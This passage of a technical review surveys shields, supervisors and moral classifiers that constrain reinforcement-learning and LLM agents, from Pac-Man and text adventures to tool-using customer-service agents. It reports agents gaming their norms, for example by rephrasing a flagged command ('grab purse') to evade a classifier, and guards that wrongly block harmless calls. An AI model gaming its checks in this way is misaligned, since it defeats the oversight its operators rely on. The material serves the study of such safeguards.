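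The main norm is that Pac-Man must be benevolent. Other norms specify that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, the supervisor translates the positions in the maze into logical facts. A theorem prover determines which moves the norms prohibit, and the supervisor removes those moves. Pac-Man then makes the best remaining move.

The logic is *defeasible*, meaning that an exception or a stronger rule can override a rule that would otherwise apply. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must not speed but is taking a dying child to hospital. If the duty to the child ranks higher, the prover derives only that duty, and speeding counts as full compliance. When every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each by how much of the norm system it violates and allows those that violate the least.

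The supervisor works without a model of the environment, so it can't calculate where a move will lead. Pac-Man can walk into a position between two vulnerable ghosts where it has to eat one. It can also eat a ghost by accident if they collide just as it reaches the special pellet.

In a maze with two protected ghosts, the agent ate an average of 1.67 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with it. The agent still won 91% of its games, but its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,216. If a ghost is worth 200 points, as in Neufeld's smaller version of the game, the uneaten ghosts account for almost all of the lost points.

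Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, a method that can find the solution whose broken constraints matter least. Each duty has a level, and the program satisfies higher levels first. In a dilemma from Plato, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs urgent help. The duty to the child has the higher level, so the program drops the dinner. Duties on the same level can have different weights, so several small duties together can outweigh a large one.

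They also encode duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty. For example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. An exception for white fences would not capture this rule, because a white fence is still a violation, though a less serious one.

When only the blue ghost was protected, the original supervisor let Pac-Man eat 10 blue ghosts in 1,000 games and the new one let it eat 1. The share of games won fell from 94.0% to 90.6%, probably because the new version makes Pac-Man lose a game rather than eat a blue ghost. With both ghosts protected, the totals were 43 with the original supervisor and 31 with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

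Another version of the rules protects the orange ghost only until Pac-Man eats a ghost. An agent that learned under this rule could break it once to be free of it afterwards. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a related problem called *norm avoidance*, in which agents game their norms much as they game their rewards.

### Learning reasons from a moral judge

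The Pac-Man researchers wrote all the norms by hand. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) designed an agent that learns its norms from a judge's comments on individual cases. In the test environment, a robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People may be standing in its way, and some fall into the water and will drown without help.

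If the robot passes a drowning person, the judge tells the robot it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The robot then adds a rule that a person in the water creates a duty to rescue them. From similar feedback, it can learn that a person on the bridge creates a duty not to push them off, and which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both.

A shield only removes actions, so it can enforce the duty not to push anyone but can't make the robot rescue someone. Dargasz therefore proposes a shield for prohibitions and a separately trained network that takes control when the robot has a duty to pursue a goal.

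In the first experiments, the robot learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. The judge giving the feedback was a program with fixed rules, so these experiments don't show how the robot would cope with inconsistent or mistaken people. The robot would prioritise its duties in whatever order its judge had taught it. Dargasz argues that a robot that had learned to put rescue first could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, though many people would disagree.

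### What the agent has learned without its shield

An agent that trains behind a strict pre-shield never tries the blocked actions, so its Q-values for them stay at their initial values. Suppose those are zero. If the allowed actions are worth 0.6, the agent will avoid the blocked ones even without the shield, but only because the initial value happens to be lower. If the allowed actions are worth −0.2 because every step is penalised, the blocked actions look better, and the agent will take one as soon as the shield is removed. A post-shield can lead to even worse behaviour after its removal if the agent has credited its dangerous choices with the results of the safe actions that replaced them.

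Pranger and Könighofer's experiments don't test this, because they compare shielded agents with agents that never had a shield. The Pac-Man experiments come closer. Neufeld trained agents that could make any move but received a fixed penalty for each one that the supervisor judged to be prohibited. These agents learn separate Q-values for the game and for the penalties, and choose the move with the highest combined value:

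$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{game}}(s,a)+w\,Q_{\text{norm}}(s,a)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the norms. Another version puts the norms strictly first and uses the game score only to choose between moves with equal expected penalties. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best, because changing it only rescales $Q_{\text{norm}}$.

The table shows results from 1,000 test games on a small grid with one ghost. Both ways of combining the values gave the same figures.

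| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Game score only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Game score and verdicts | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Game score and verdicts | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training on the verdicts reduced violations by 83% even with the supervisor off. Turning the supervisor on removed nearly all the remaining violations and slightly improved the agent's play. The agent trained on the game score alone played much worse with the supervisor on, because its plans relied on moves the supervisor blocked.

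These agents had tried prohibited moves during training and were penalised for them. An agent behind a shield that blocks such moves doesn't learn from those penalties, so the 83% figure is probably too optimistic for it.

In the larger maze, the agent trained on the verdicts ate 0.034 ghosts per game without the supervisor. That was slightly fewer than the 0.043 with the supervisor alone, perhaps because the trained agent had learned to stay out of traps. Using both reduced the figure to 0.021. The version that put norms strictly first never left its starting position, where it could not break a norm.

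An agent trained on the supervisor's verdicts can also be slower to adapt when the norms change. Neufeld added a rule that permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. With the supervisor on, an agent trained only on the game score ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent trained on the new verdicts still ate almost no ghosts of either colour, because the features it learned from counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. After Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour and retrained it, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and a total of 20 orange ones over the 1,000 games.

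## Learned moral classifiers that steer game-playing agents

Pac-Man's supervisor needed only a few norms about ghosts, so a person could write them all down. In a text adventure game, the player can type almost any command, so nobody could list every way to do wrong. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) instead used a classifier trained on people's moral judgements. The classifier has none of a shield's formal guarantees, but it can assess actions that no rule-writer anticipated. The paper also tested an oracle recogniser, which makes it possible to calculate the share of the gap closed.

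### The Jiminy Cricket games

The Jiminy Cricket benchmark consists of 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. In each game, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open window", and reads what happens. Players earn points by solving puzzles.

Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months marking the morally significant events in over 400,000 lines of source code. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. The labels don't depend on the player's reasons, so a theft counts as bad even if it was justified.

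The points in these games are a poor guide to whether an action is moral. In expert walkthroughs, which take a direct route to the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

The agent has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands that suit the scene, and a second network learns a Q-value for each. The agent then draws a command at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the Q-values. The classifier is another language model, RoBERTa-large, trained on everyday moral judgements. It reads each command as a sentence, such as "I open window.", and returns a score $f(a)$ for how immoral it is. If the score passes a threshold $\tau$, the software lowers the Q-value:

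$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau]$$

Here $c$ is the scene, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is policy shaping, because the game's reward stays the same. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 10, which effectively bans flagged commands. Suppose the Q-values are 6 for "take purse", 5 for "talk to woman" and 4 for "go north". Without the classifier, the agent takes the purse 67% of the time. If the classifier flags the theft, the Q-value for "take purse" falls to −4 and the agent takes the purse about once in 11,000 attempts. If the classifier flags all three commands, all three Q-values fall by 10 and the probabilities don't change.

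In the results table, immorality is the total seriousness of the harm the agent does to others in an episode of up to 100 commands, averaged over all the games and five starting points in each.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Trained agent, no classifier | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Trained agent with classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
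| Trained agent with oracle | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

The classifier closed $(3.13-1.90)/(3.13-0.13)=41\%$ of the gap while hardly reducing progress. According to the paper's text, immorality fell by 64%, with improvements in 23 games, but its results show a 39% reduction and improvements in 22 games.

Just over half of the improvement comes from two games, Starcross and Moonmist, where the unsteered agent did far more harm than in the other games. Without them, the classifier closes about 27% of the gap. The agents also complete so little of each game that the results are weak evidence of how the classifier would affect a competent player. In the expert walkthroughs, finishing these games by a direct route involves several times as much harm as the agents ever did.

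The classifier was weak. It was right 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions, and it scored an immoral command above a harmless one in 72.5% of pairs drawn from these games. Its only input was the command, so "I open window." got the same score in the player's own house and in a stranger's. The researchers used the games' labels to set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless commands, which gave the classifier a slight advantage.

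### Penalising the choice or the reward

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same score. *Soft shaping* removes the threshold and subtracts $\gamma f(a)$ from every Q-value. *Reward shaping* does not change how the agent chooses actions from its Q-values, but subtracts 0.5 from its reward each time it does something the classifier flags.

| Method | Immorality with classifier | Completed with classifier | Immorality with oracle |
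|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.6% | 0.13 |
| Soft policy shaping | 2.42 | 3.1% | |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.7% | 1.26 |

Soft shaping did worse on both counts because it responds to meaningless differences in score. Suppose two harmless commands score 0.05 and 0.30. With $\gamma=10$, they lose 0.5 and 3.0, which makes the second about 12 times less likely relative to the first. With the researchers' threshold of 0.39, neither loses anything.

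Reward shaping was weaker than policy shaping even with the oracle. Its penalty was 0.5, so a theft that earns five points is still worth 4.5, and the agent still has an incentive to steal. Policy shaping used a penalty of 10, so part of the difference may come from the size of the penalty, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the method. Reward shaping also works only after the agent has done something wrong and been penalised, while policy shaping reduced immoral actions from the beginning of training.

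A reward penalty, however, can reflect what happened after the command, which sometimes decides whether it was wrong. It can also lower the Q-values of the steps that lead up to a violation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every term added to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit. In these games, an agent might learn to type "grab purse" if the classifier flags only "take purse". Policy shaping during training carries a similar risk, because the agent learns which wordings the classifier doesn't flag.

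The share of the gap closed is a misleading way to compare the methods, because each has its own oracle. Reward shaping closed 52% of its gap and policy shaping closed 41%, but less harm remained with policy shaping.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to judge how pleasant a situation is. Overall immorality was 2.44, higher than with the main classifier, but immorality from the gravest acts, such as killing, was lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.054.

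### A larger moral model

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, returned to the same games with Delphi, a model of 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. Because running Delphi on every command would have taken too much computation, they had it judge the actions in transcripts of other games in advance, then used its verdicts to train the small model that proposes commands. Each example counted in proportion to $1-P(\text{bad})$, so an action that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad counted a tenth as much as a harmless one. The resulting agent, GALAD, is less likely to propose stealing the purse.

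The researchers ignored the seriousness of each act, so their harm scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Agent | Harm | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral model | 2.35 | 3.5% |
| Classifier from 2021 | 1.48 | 3.4% |
| Classifier from 2021, command generator trained on more games | 2.16 | 3.6% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.8% |
| GALAD with a reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.5% |
| GALAD with oracle | 0.45 | 3.5% |

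GALAD closed about 57% of the gap between the agent with no moral model and the oracle, and the 2021 classifier closed about 46%. Both figures are rough because the oracle used GALAD's command generator and the agent with no moral model used a different one. The generator can affect harm considerably: with the same classifier, training the generator on more games raised harm from 1.48 to 2.16.

The oracle's labels are open to dispute. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. The workers agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and with the full label, including its seriousness, 24% of the time. When two of the original annotators labelled the same 42 scenes, they always agreed on the broad category. The annotators shared a rulebook that disregards context, whereas the crowdworkers judged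 each act in context. The oracle is therefore perfect only at applying that rulebook, and an agent that matched it exactly would still do things that many people consider wrong and avoid others that they consider fine.

### Steering a finished agent

Both studies built moral judgement into the agent's training. A company may instead want to steer an agent it already has, or to change the norm later without retraining. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested steering without retraining on MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text games. The player picks from a list of options instead of typing, and each scene has labels for 13 kinds of violation, such as deception, killing and stealing.

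For each of ten games, the researchers trained an agent purely to score points. They also trained a small classifier for each of the ten commonest kinds of violation, using different games from the benchmark. To steer an agent away from one kind, the software turns the classifier's raw scores $C(a)$ into probabilities that favour the options least likely to be violations, and mixes them with the agent's own:

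$$P_{\text{class}}(a)=\frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-C(a')}},\qquad \pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{class}}(a)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the agent plays as trained, and at $\alpha=1$ the classifier alone determines its actions. Suppose the agent would kill a guard 90% of the time, bribe him 6% and sneak past 4%, while the classifier for killing gives these options 2%, 49% and 49%. With $\alpha=0.5$, the agent kills the guard 46% of the time. Mixing can reduce an action's original probability by at most a fraction $\alpha$, even if the classifier gives that action zero probability. The Jiminy Cricket penalty would have almost eliminated the killing.

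The table gives violations relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose violations are set at 100, and points as a percentage of the maximum. For the steered agents and the oracle, the deception and killing columns each come from agents steered away from that behaviour.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
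| Steered, $\alpha=0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Steered, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, $\alpha=1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Trained with a classifier penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to behave morally | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 77 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 34 | 30 |

Measured by total violations, steering with $\alpha=0.5$ closed 78% of the gap between the points-trained agent and the oracle, but so did choosing actions at random. The games often reward wrongdoing, so an agent that stops pursuing points commits fewer violations even without steering.

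The totals are also averages over agents that were each trying to avoid a different kind of violation, such as deception or killing. The researchers counted all the violations each agent committed, including the kinds it was free to commit. They did the same for the oracle, so 82 isn't the lowest total that perfect recognition could reach. An oracle that avoided every kind at once would presumably do better.

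The columns for single violations are more informative. When the classifier made every choice, it closed 72% of the gap for deception and 85% for killing, compared with 39% and 47% for random choice. So the classifiers recognise violations in games they haven't seen. At $\alpha=0.5$, however, agents steered away from killing still killed as often as agents playing at random.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method gives better alignment than earlier ones, including an agent trained with a classifier penalty. That agent used the Jiminy Cricket rule during training, with classifiers for immoral acts, power-seeking and harm to other characters' wellbeing. With $\alpha=0.5$, the steered agents had lower scores on each of the ten kinds of violation. But each score came from a different agent steered on that one target, while the penalty-trained agent had to avoid everything at once.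 The penalty-trained agent also kept 93% of the points, while the steered agents kept 53%. At $\alpha=0.2$, the steered agents matched its total of 106 violations but earned 19.2 points, compared with its 27.7. These results favour the penalty where retraining is possible. The advantages of steering at test time are that it saves hours of training for every game and lets the operator choose a new target at any moment.

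Steering agents away from one kind of violation can affect how often they commit others. Agents steered away from killing also tended to cause less physical harm, but killing and deception were negatively correlated, probably because many scenes offer a lie as the alternative to violence. Steering can also increase violations, so whoever controls the classifier can undo much of what the training achieved. When the researchers set the software to favour violations, with $\alpha=0.8$, the penalty-trained agents' deception rose from 98 to 162 and their killings from 102 to 163.

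### When violations are rare

On average, Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers found 89.6% of violations and were right about 88.8% of choices. These figures are less impressive than they look because violations are rare. For killing or trespassing, the researchers had about 100 violations and nearly 20,000 harmless choices.

Take a classifier that catches 90% of violations and passes 89% of harmless choices. The paper doesn't report the second figure, but it must be close to the overall accuracy, because nearly all choices are harmless. Among 20,000 choices that include 100 violations, the classifier flags

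$$0.90\times100=90\ \text{violations}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.11\times19{,}900\approx2{,}189\ \text{harmless choices}$$

Only $90/2{,}279$, or about 4%, of the flagged choices are violations.

F1 combines the share of violations found, $R$, with the share of flags that are correct, $P$, so $P$ can be calculated from the published F1 scores as $P=F_1R/(2R-F_1)$. The share of correct flags is 11% for killing, 6% for stealing and 1% for fairness, but 45% for physical harm, which is much more common in these games.

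Training contributes to the problem because the researchers showed each classifier equal numbers of violations and harmless choices, so its scores reflect a violation rate of one half. If it puts the odds of a violation at 9 to 1, the true odds are 200 times lower, which is a probability of about 4%. Subtracting $\ln 200\approx5.3$ from the raw score before applying a threshold corrects for this. The correction doesn't help the mixing formula, though, because subtracting the same number from every option's score leaves $P_{\text{class}}$ unchanged.

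False alarms can block progress if the agent is barred from every choice the classifier flags. If a quest requires 20 particular harmless moves and the classifier flags 11% of harmless moves, the chance that it allows all 20 is $0.89^{20}$, or about 10%. Trying again doesn't help, because the same option in the same scene gets the same score. In Jiminy Cricket, where the classifier flagged 10% of harmless commands, progress hardly fell. The agents rarely got far enough to need a long chain of moves, and they could often type the same command in other words.

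Most of the points lost in MACHIAVELLI are lost because the mixing formula gives the classifier control even when there is nothing to prevent, not because of false alarms. The oracle makes no mistakes and still earned only 13.1 points, close to random play, because it ignores points. If one choice in 200 is a killing and each scene offers five options, at least 97% of scenes contain no killing. With $\alpha=0.5$, the classifier still makes half the decisions in those scenes, and it ranks the harmless options by small differences in its scores that are unrelated to winning. Over ten moves, the trained agent has a one in 1,024 chance of making every decision.

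Mujtaba and colleagues argue that false positives matter less in these games because they only make the agent more cautious, and suggest adjusting the thresholds in future work. A threshold would help most if the software used it to decide when to intervene. The software would then leave the agent's choice alone in the great majority of scenes, as the penalty-trained agent's classifiers did.

### Stronger language models in the same games

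The classifiers in these experiments are small, and current language models would probably make far fewer mistakes. *DecodingTrust* (2023) used Jiminy Cricket scenes to test how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could label actions as bad, good or neutral. Its prompt included the game's description of what happened after the action, which was not part of the 2021 classifier's input.

Language models have also become much better players. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 25 Infocom games for up to 500 steps, using the Jiminy Cricket labels to measure harm. GPT-5 got through 37.8% of the average game without hints and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Its harm score rose from 17.2 to 21.8 with the hints, although some models, including o3, made more progress and did slightly less harm with them. No moral classifier steered these models, and the runs were too long to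 compare their harm scores with the 2021 totals. But the models reach parts of the games that the earlier agents never did, where there are new chances to do wrong, so they would be a much harder test for a recogniser.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the options open to a stronger player, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two MACHIAVELLI games. Avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% in one game with no loss of reward, and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other, where the player kept 76% of its reward. The paper used Sonnet 4.5's labels for violations instead of the benchmark's annotations, so these figures leave out any violation that the player model itself failed to recognise.

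## Runtime shields for language-model agents that use tools

In the text adventures, a classifier could judge most commands by their wording. An agent in a business acts through *tool calls*, in which it writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and software runs the tool. When the phone company's assistant writes a call that changes a delivery address, the wording doesn't show whether the call complies, because that depends on earlier steps, such as whether the assistant has confirmed who the customer is. The rules are in a manual written for staff, and the assistant can break them by failing to make a required call as well as by making a forbidden one. If the manual says to block the line when a customer loses a phone, an assistant that just apologises and ends the chat has violated it.

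*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classified the requirements in three policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Of the 121 requirements, a program could check only 15 from the arguments of a tool call alone. The other 106 depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results, and 30 of those also prescribe an order of steps, 27 of them in the phone company's policy.

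The tools often don't enforce the policy. For example, the airline's cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even if the fare rules forbid it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that in 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline tasks, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

### From a travel manual to a shield

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a written manual. In its business-travel example, the manual has three rules. The agent must check the distance before any booking. It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. It may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

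A language model first translates the manual into temporal logic. The rule about checking the distance becomes

$$\neg(\text{train booked}\lor\text{flight booked})\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{distance checked}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ means "weak until": the agent may not book anything until it checks the distance, and may never book if it never checks. The rule about short trips becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{distance short}\rightarrow\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{flight booked})$$

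where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always". An agent could satisfy both formulas by checking the distance and then stopping, so the translation adds a duty, with $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually":

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{train booking confirmed}\lor\text{flight booking confirmed})$$

The delivery robot's safety formulas excluded such duties. Here the agent has to make a special call to end the task, and MENTOR can refuse that call while a duty is unmet. MENTOR's formulas apply to each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

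The business-class rule restricts an argument of a tool call, not the order of steps, so it becomes a constraint for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver can also repair a call that fails the constraint, for example by finding that economy class on the same route passes.

As in classical shield synthesis, the software then treats the task as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which determines their results. At each point, it marks a call as *unsafe* if the call breaks a rule or makes a later breach unavoidable, and as *progressing* if it helps to fulfil an open duty. The agent may still make calls that are neither.

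The formal checks need structured facts, but users and some tools produce ordinary prose. A second language model, the *labeller*, turns the request into a record (Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent) and gives each free-text result one of a few fixed labels, such as "500 km or more". The checks treat these labels as true.

| Step | Agent's call | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
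| 1 | Book a train | Blocked | The agent must check the distance first |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocked | The agent must check the distance first |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allowed | The result is 700 km, and a booking is still due |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocked | MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allowed | The duty is fulfilled and the agent may finish |

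MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The *prompt shield* replaces the tool's result with text that quotes the rule and gives a call that would comply. The *token shield* also changes the agent's token probabilities while it writes a call. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names, and it adds $\eta b$ to the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call, where $b$ starts at 1 and grows each time the agent postpones that call. The token shield requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't give.

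### Success in all five runs

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and report the probability that all five runs succeed. A run succeeds only if the agent finishes the task and follows the manual. This measure is strict, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently in each run, would pass only 59% of tasks. The tasks come from two benchmarks, AgentOrca and MANTRA, and the same group created MANTRA. The table shows results for the prompt shield. Its last column gives the relative reduction in failures because no oracle was available.

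| Tasks | Agent | No shield | MENTOR | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrca, bank | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 76% | 76% |
| AgentOrca, bank | Qwen3.6 27B | 82% | 90% | 44% |
| MANTRA, operations | Gemma 4 E4B | 51% | 72% | 43% |
| MANTRA, operations | GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 77% | 39% |
| MANTRA, retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% | 24% |
| MANTRA, retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% | 4% |

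Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did better on the operations tasks with the shield than either commercial model did without one. Haiku's gain on the retail tasks is well within the margin of error. Each set has only 39 to 57 tasks, and some baselines vary between experiments. For example, Qwen3 8B without a shield passed 45% of the operations tasks in the main results but 28% in a later comparison. Gains of a few points are therefore little evidence that the shield helps, but the gains for weak agents on the bank tasks are too large to be noise.

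Text advice works only if the agent follows it. In one task, the agent had to check a food inventory before treating a patient for low magnesium. Llama 3.1 tried to give the patient milk straight away. The prompt shield blocked this and suggested the inventory check, but Llama made other calls, tried the milk again and never treated the patient. The token shield prevented Llama from writing the unsafe call, and it then checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese. On that set of tasks, Llama passed at most 14% with text advice and 42% with the token shield. Gemma 4, which follows advice better, passed 72% of the operations tasks with text advice and 57% with the token shield.

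### Blocking compared with guidance

A shield that only blocks calls can make an agent succeed less often than it would with no shield. DynaGuard is a language model trained to judge whether an agent's behaviour follows a written policy. When it blocked every call it judged a violation, Gemma 4's success on the operations tasks fell from 51% to 28%. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with Qwen3 32B on retail tasks. DynaGuard raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 38% to 77%, but the share that both followed the policy and completed the task fell from 26% to 10%.

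One reason is that agents repeat refused calls. An agent chooses its next call from the text so far, and a refusal changes little of that text. The request, the tools and usually the agent's plan stay the same, so the same call often still looks best. AgentSpec, a system of fixed rules, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs on one travel task and suggested no alternative. In five runs the agent never booked a flight.

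Agents have even more trouble recovering from a wrong refusal. On one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Its input included only the calls that had gone through, so it kept giving the same reason for refusing. Gemma 4 kept repeating the same three lookups until it ran out of steps.

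Such loops don't explain every loss. On the operations tasks, Llama 3.1 made 18.1 calls per task with DynaGuard and 4.8 without it, while Qwen3 made 13.3 with it and 4.3 without. Gemma 4 made about five with or without it, so its fall to 28% probably comes from wrong refusals, after which the model abandoned the task.

Even a brief explanation of why a call was blocked helps the agent. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Returning the broken rule with a hint led to fewer repeated calls than simply denying the call, and raised task success for four of five Qwen models. Strong agents may need less help. On 43 of the operations tasks, Qwen3.6 passed 77% with AgentSpec's rules and 70% with MENTOR, though this difference could be due to chance.

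Guidance also addresses violations that blocking can't. Many guards run only when the agent proposes to change data, so they may have nothing to check when an assistant skips a diagnostic step or gives a customer instructions in the wrong order. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the verifier runs before every action that could first break it. A later check may find the skipped step, but only after the agent has broken the procedure.

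PolicyGuide has a language model read the conversation before the agent answers each customer message. The model finds the agent's place in a graph of required steps and inserts a message naming the next step. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised the share of telecom tasks on which all four runs succeeded from 19% to 61%. PolicyGuard, which also uses GPT-5.4 but checks only tool calls that change data, reached 20%. On the retail tasks, where the order of steps hardly matters, the agent alone, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide all scored between 60% and 61%.

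On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the agent alone passed 25%. Giving it only the graph raised this to 33%, and adding a verifier that used the plain policy instead of the graph raised it to 35%. Combining the verifier with the graph raised it to 68%. An agent that has been given instructions can apparently still lose track of which step it is on, which is a practical example of the gap between judging and acting.

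An agent can skip required steps and still leave the database in the correct final state, so Kang and colleagues also checked whether agents had followed the telecom procedure in order. With PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right outcome by the right steps in 56% of runs, compared with 18% for the unguided agent and 13% with PolicyGuard.

### Judges, rules and solvers

A language-model judge can read any policy and any conversation, but its verdicts vary between runs. DynaGuard blocked the first business-class request in 12 runs and allowed it in two others. PolicyGuide does better partly because of its graph and partly because it uses a much larger model, so DynaGuard's failures are not a fair measure of what judges can do.

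Rules written as code give the same verdict every time. Reddy and colleagues wrote four small programs, called gates, that read the airline's database before a call changes it. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success in a single run rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. For the newer GPT-5.2, single-run success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. In one task, a customer tells a false story to get a cancellation. The gates look up the booking instead of relying on the story, and agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them. Gates are useful only where the tools allow forbidden changes. The shop's tools already refuse them, and adding gates there produced no gain.

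Rules extracted by a model scale better than handwritten ones. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, used GPT-4o to pull policies out of long documents, turn them into temporal-logic rules, split vague rules into checkable ones and merge duplicates. Because some of these rules will be wrong, each rule $r$ gets a weight $\theta_r$ learned from labelled examples. Language models and other tools establish the facts, and the probability of taking or not taking an action grows with the total weight of the rules it satisfies:

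$$P\propto\exp\sum_r\theta_r\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rule } r \text{ holds}],\qquad \text{allow if } P(\text{act})-P(\text{don't act})\ge\epsilon$$

If acting breaks one rule of weight 2 and not acting breaks none, the difference is −0.76. If the rule is doubtful and has a weight of 0.1, the difference is only −0.05, so with $\epsilon=-0.1$ that rule alone can't make the shield block the action.

ShieldAgent classified about 91% of recorded runs correctly, falsely rejected 4.8% of safe ones and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. GPT-4o, given the whole policy in one prompt, was about 75% accurate and identified 31.5% of the broken rules. It identified more when asked about each rule in turn, but falsely rejected 15% to 18% of the safe runs. When Chen and colleagues connected ShieldAgent to a working web agent and returned its verdicts as feedback, the share of successful tasks that complied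 with policy rose from 45% to 64%, averaged over six websites. This gain is much smaller than 91% accuracy might suggest, and it again depends on how the agent responds to the feedback.

A formal checker can guarantee more. Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, uses an SMT solver to check temporal rules while the agent writes a call. If the call would break a rule, the agent has to write another. Every run complied for every model. The researchers measured compliance against the rules they had encoded, so this shows that enforcement worked but doesn't show whether the rules captured the policy. Compliance also didn't ensure success. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 70% to 100%, but its success rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%.

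The table compares who writes the rules and what each check costs.

| Shield | What judges the call | Who writes the rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuide | Language model with a graph of steps | GPT-5.4, checked by the researchers | $0.34 to $0.56 and over five times the running time per task |
| ShieldAgent | Weighted rules, with models supplying the facts | GPT-4o, with optional expert review | 10 to 11 GPT-4o queries and 31 to 34 seconds per run checked |
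| Gates | Short programs | The researchers | No model calls |
| Agent-C | SMT solver | The researchers, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test | 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 unguarded |
| MENTOR | Game graph and SMT solver, with a model as labeller | Claude Opus 5, once per manual | 0.06 to 1.24 cents per task for labelling |

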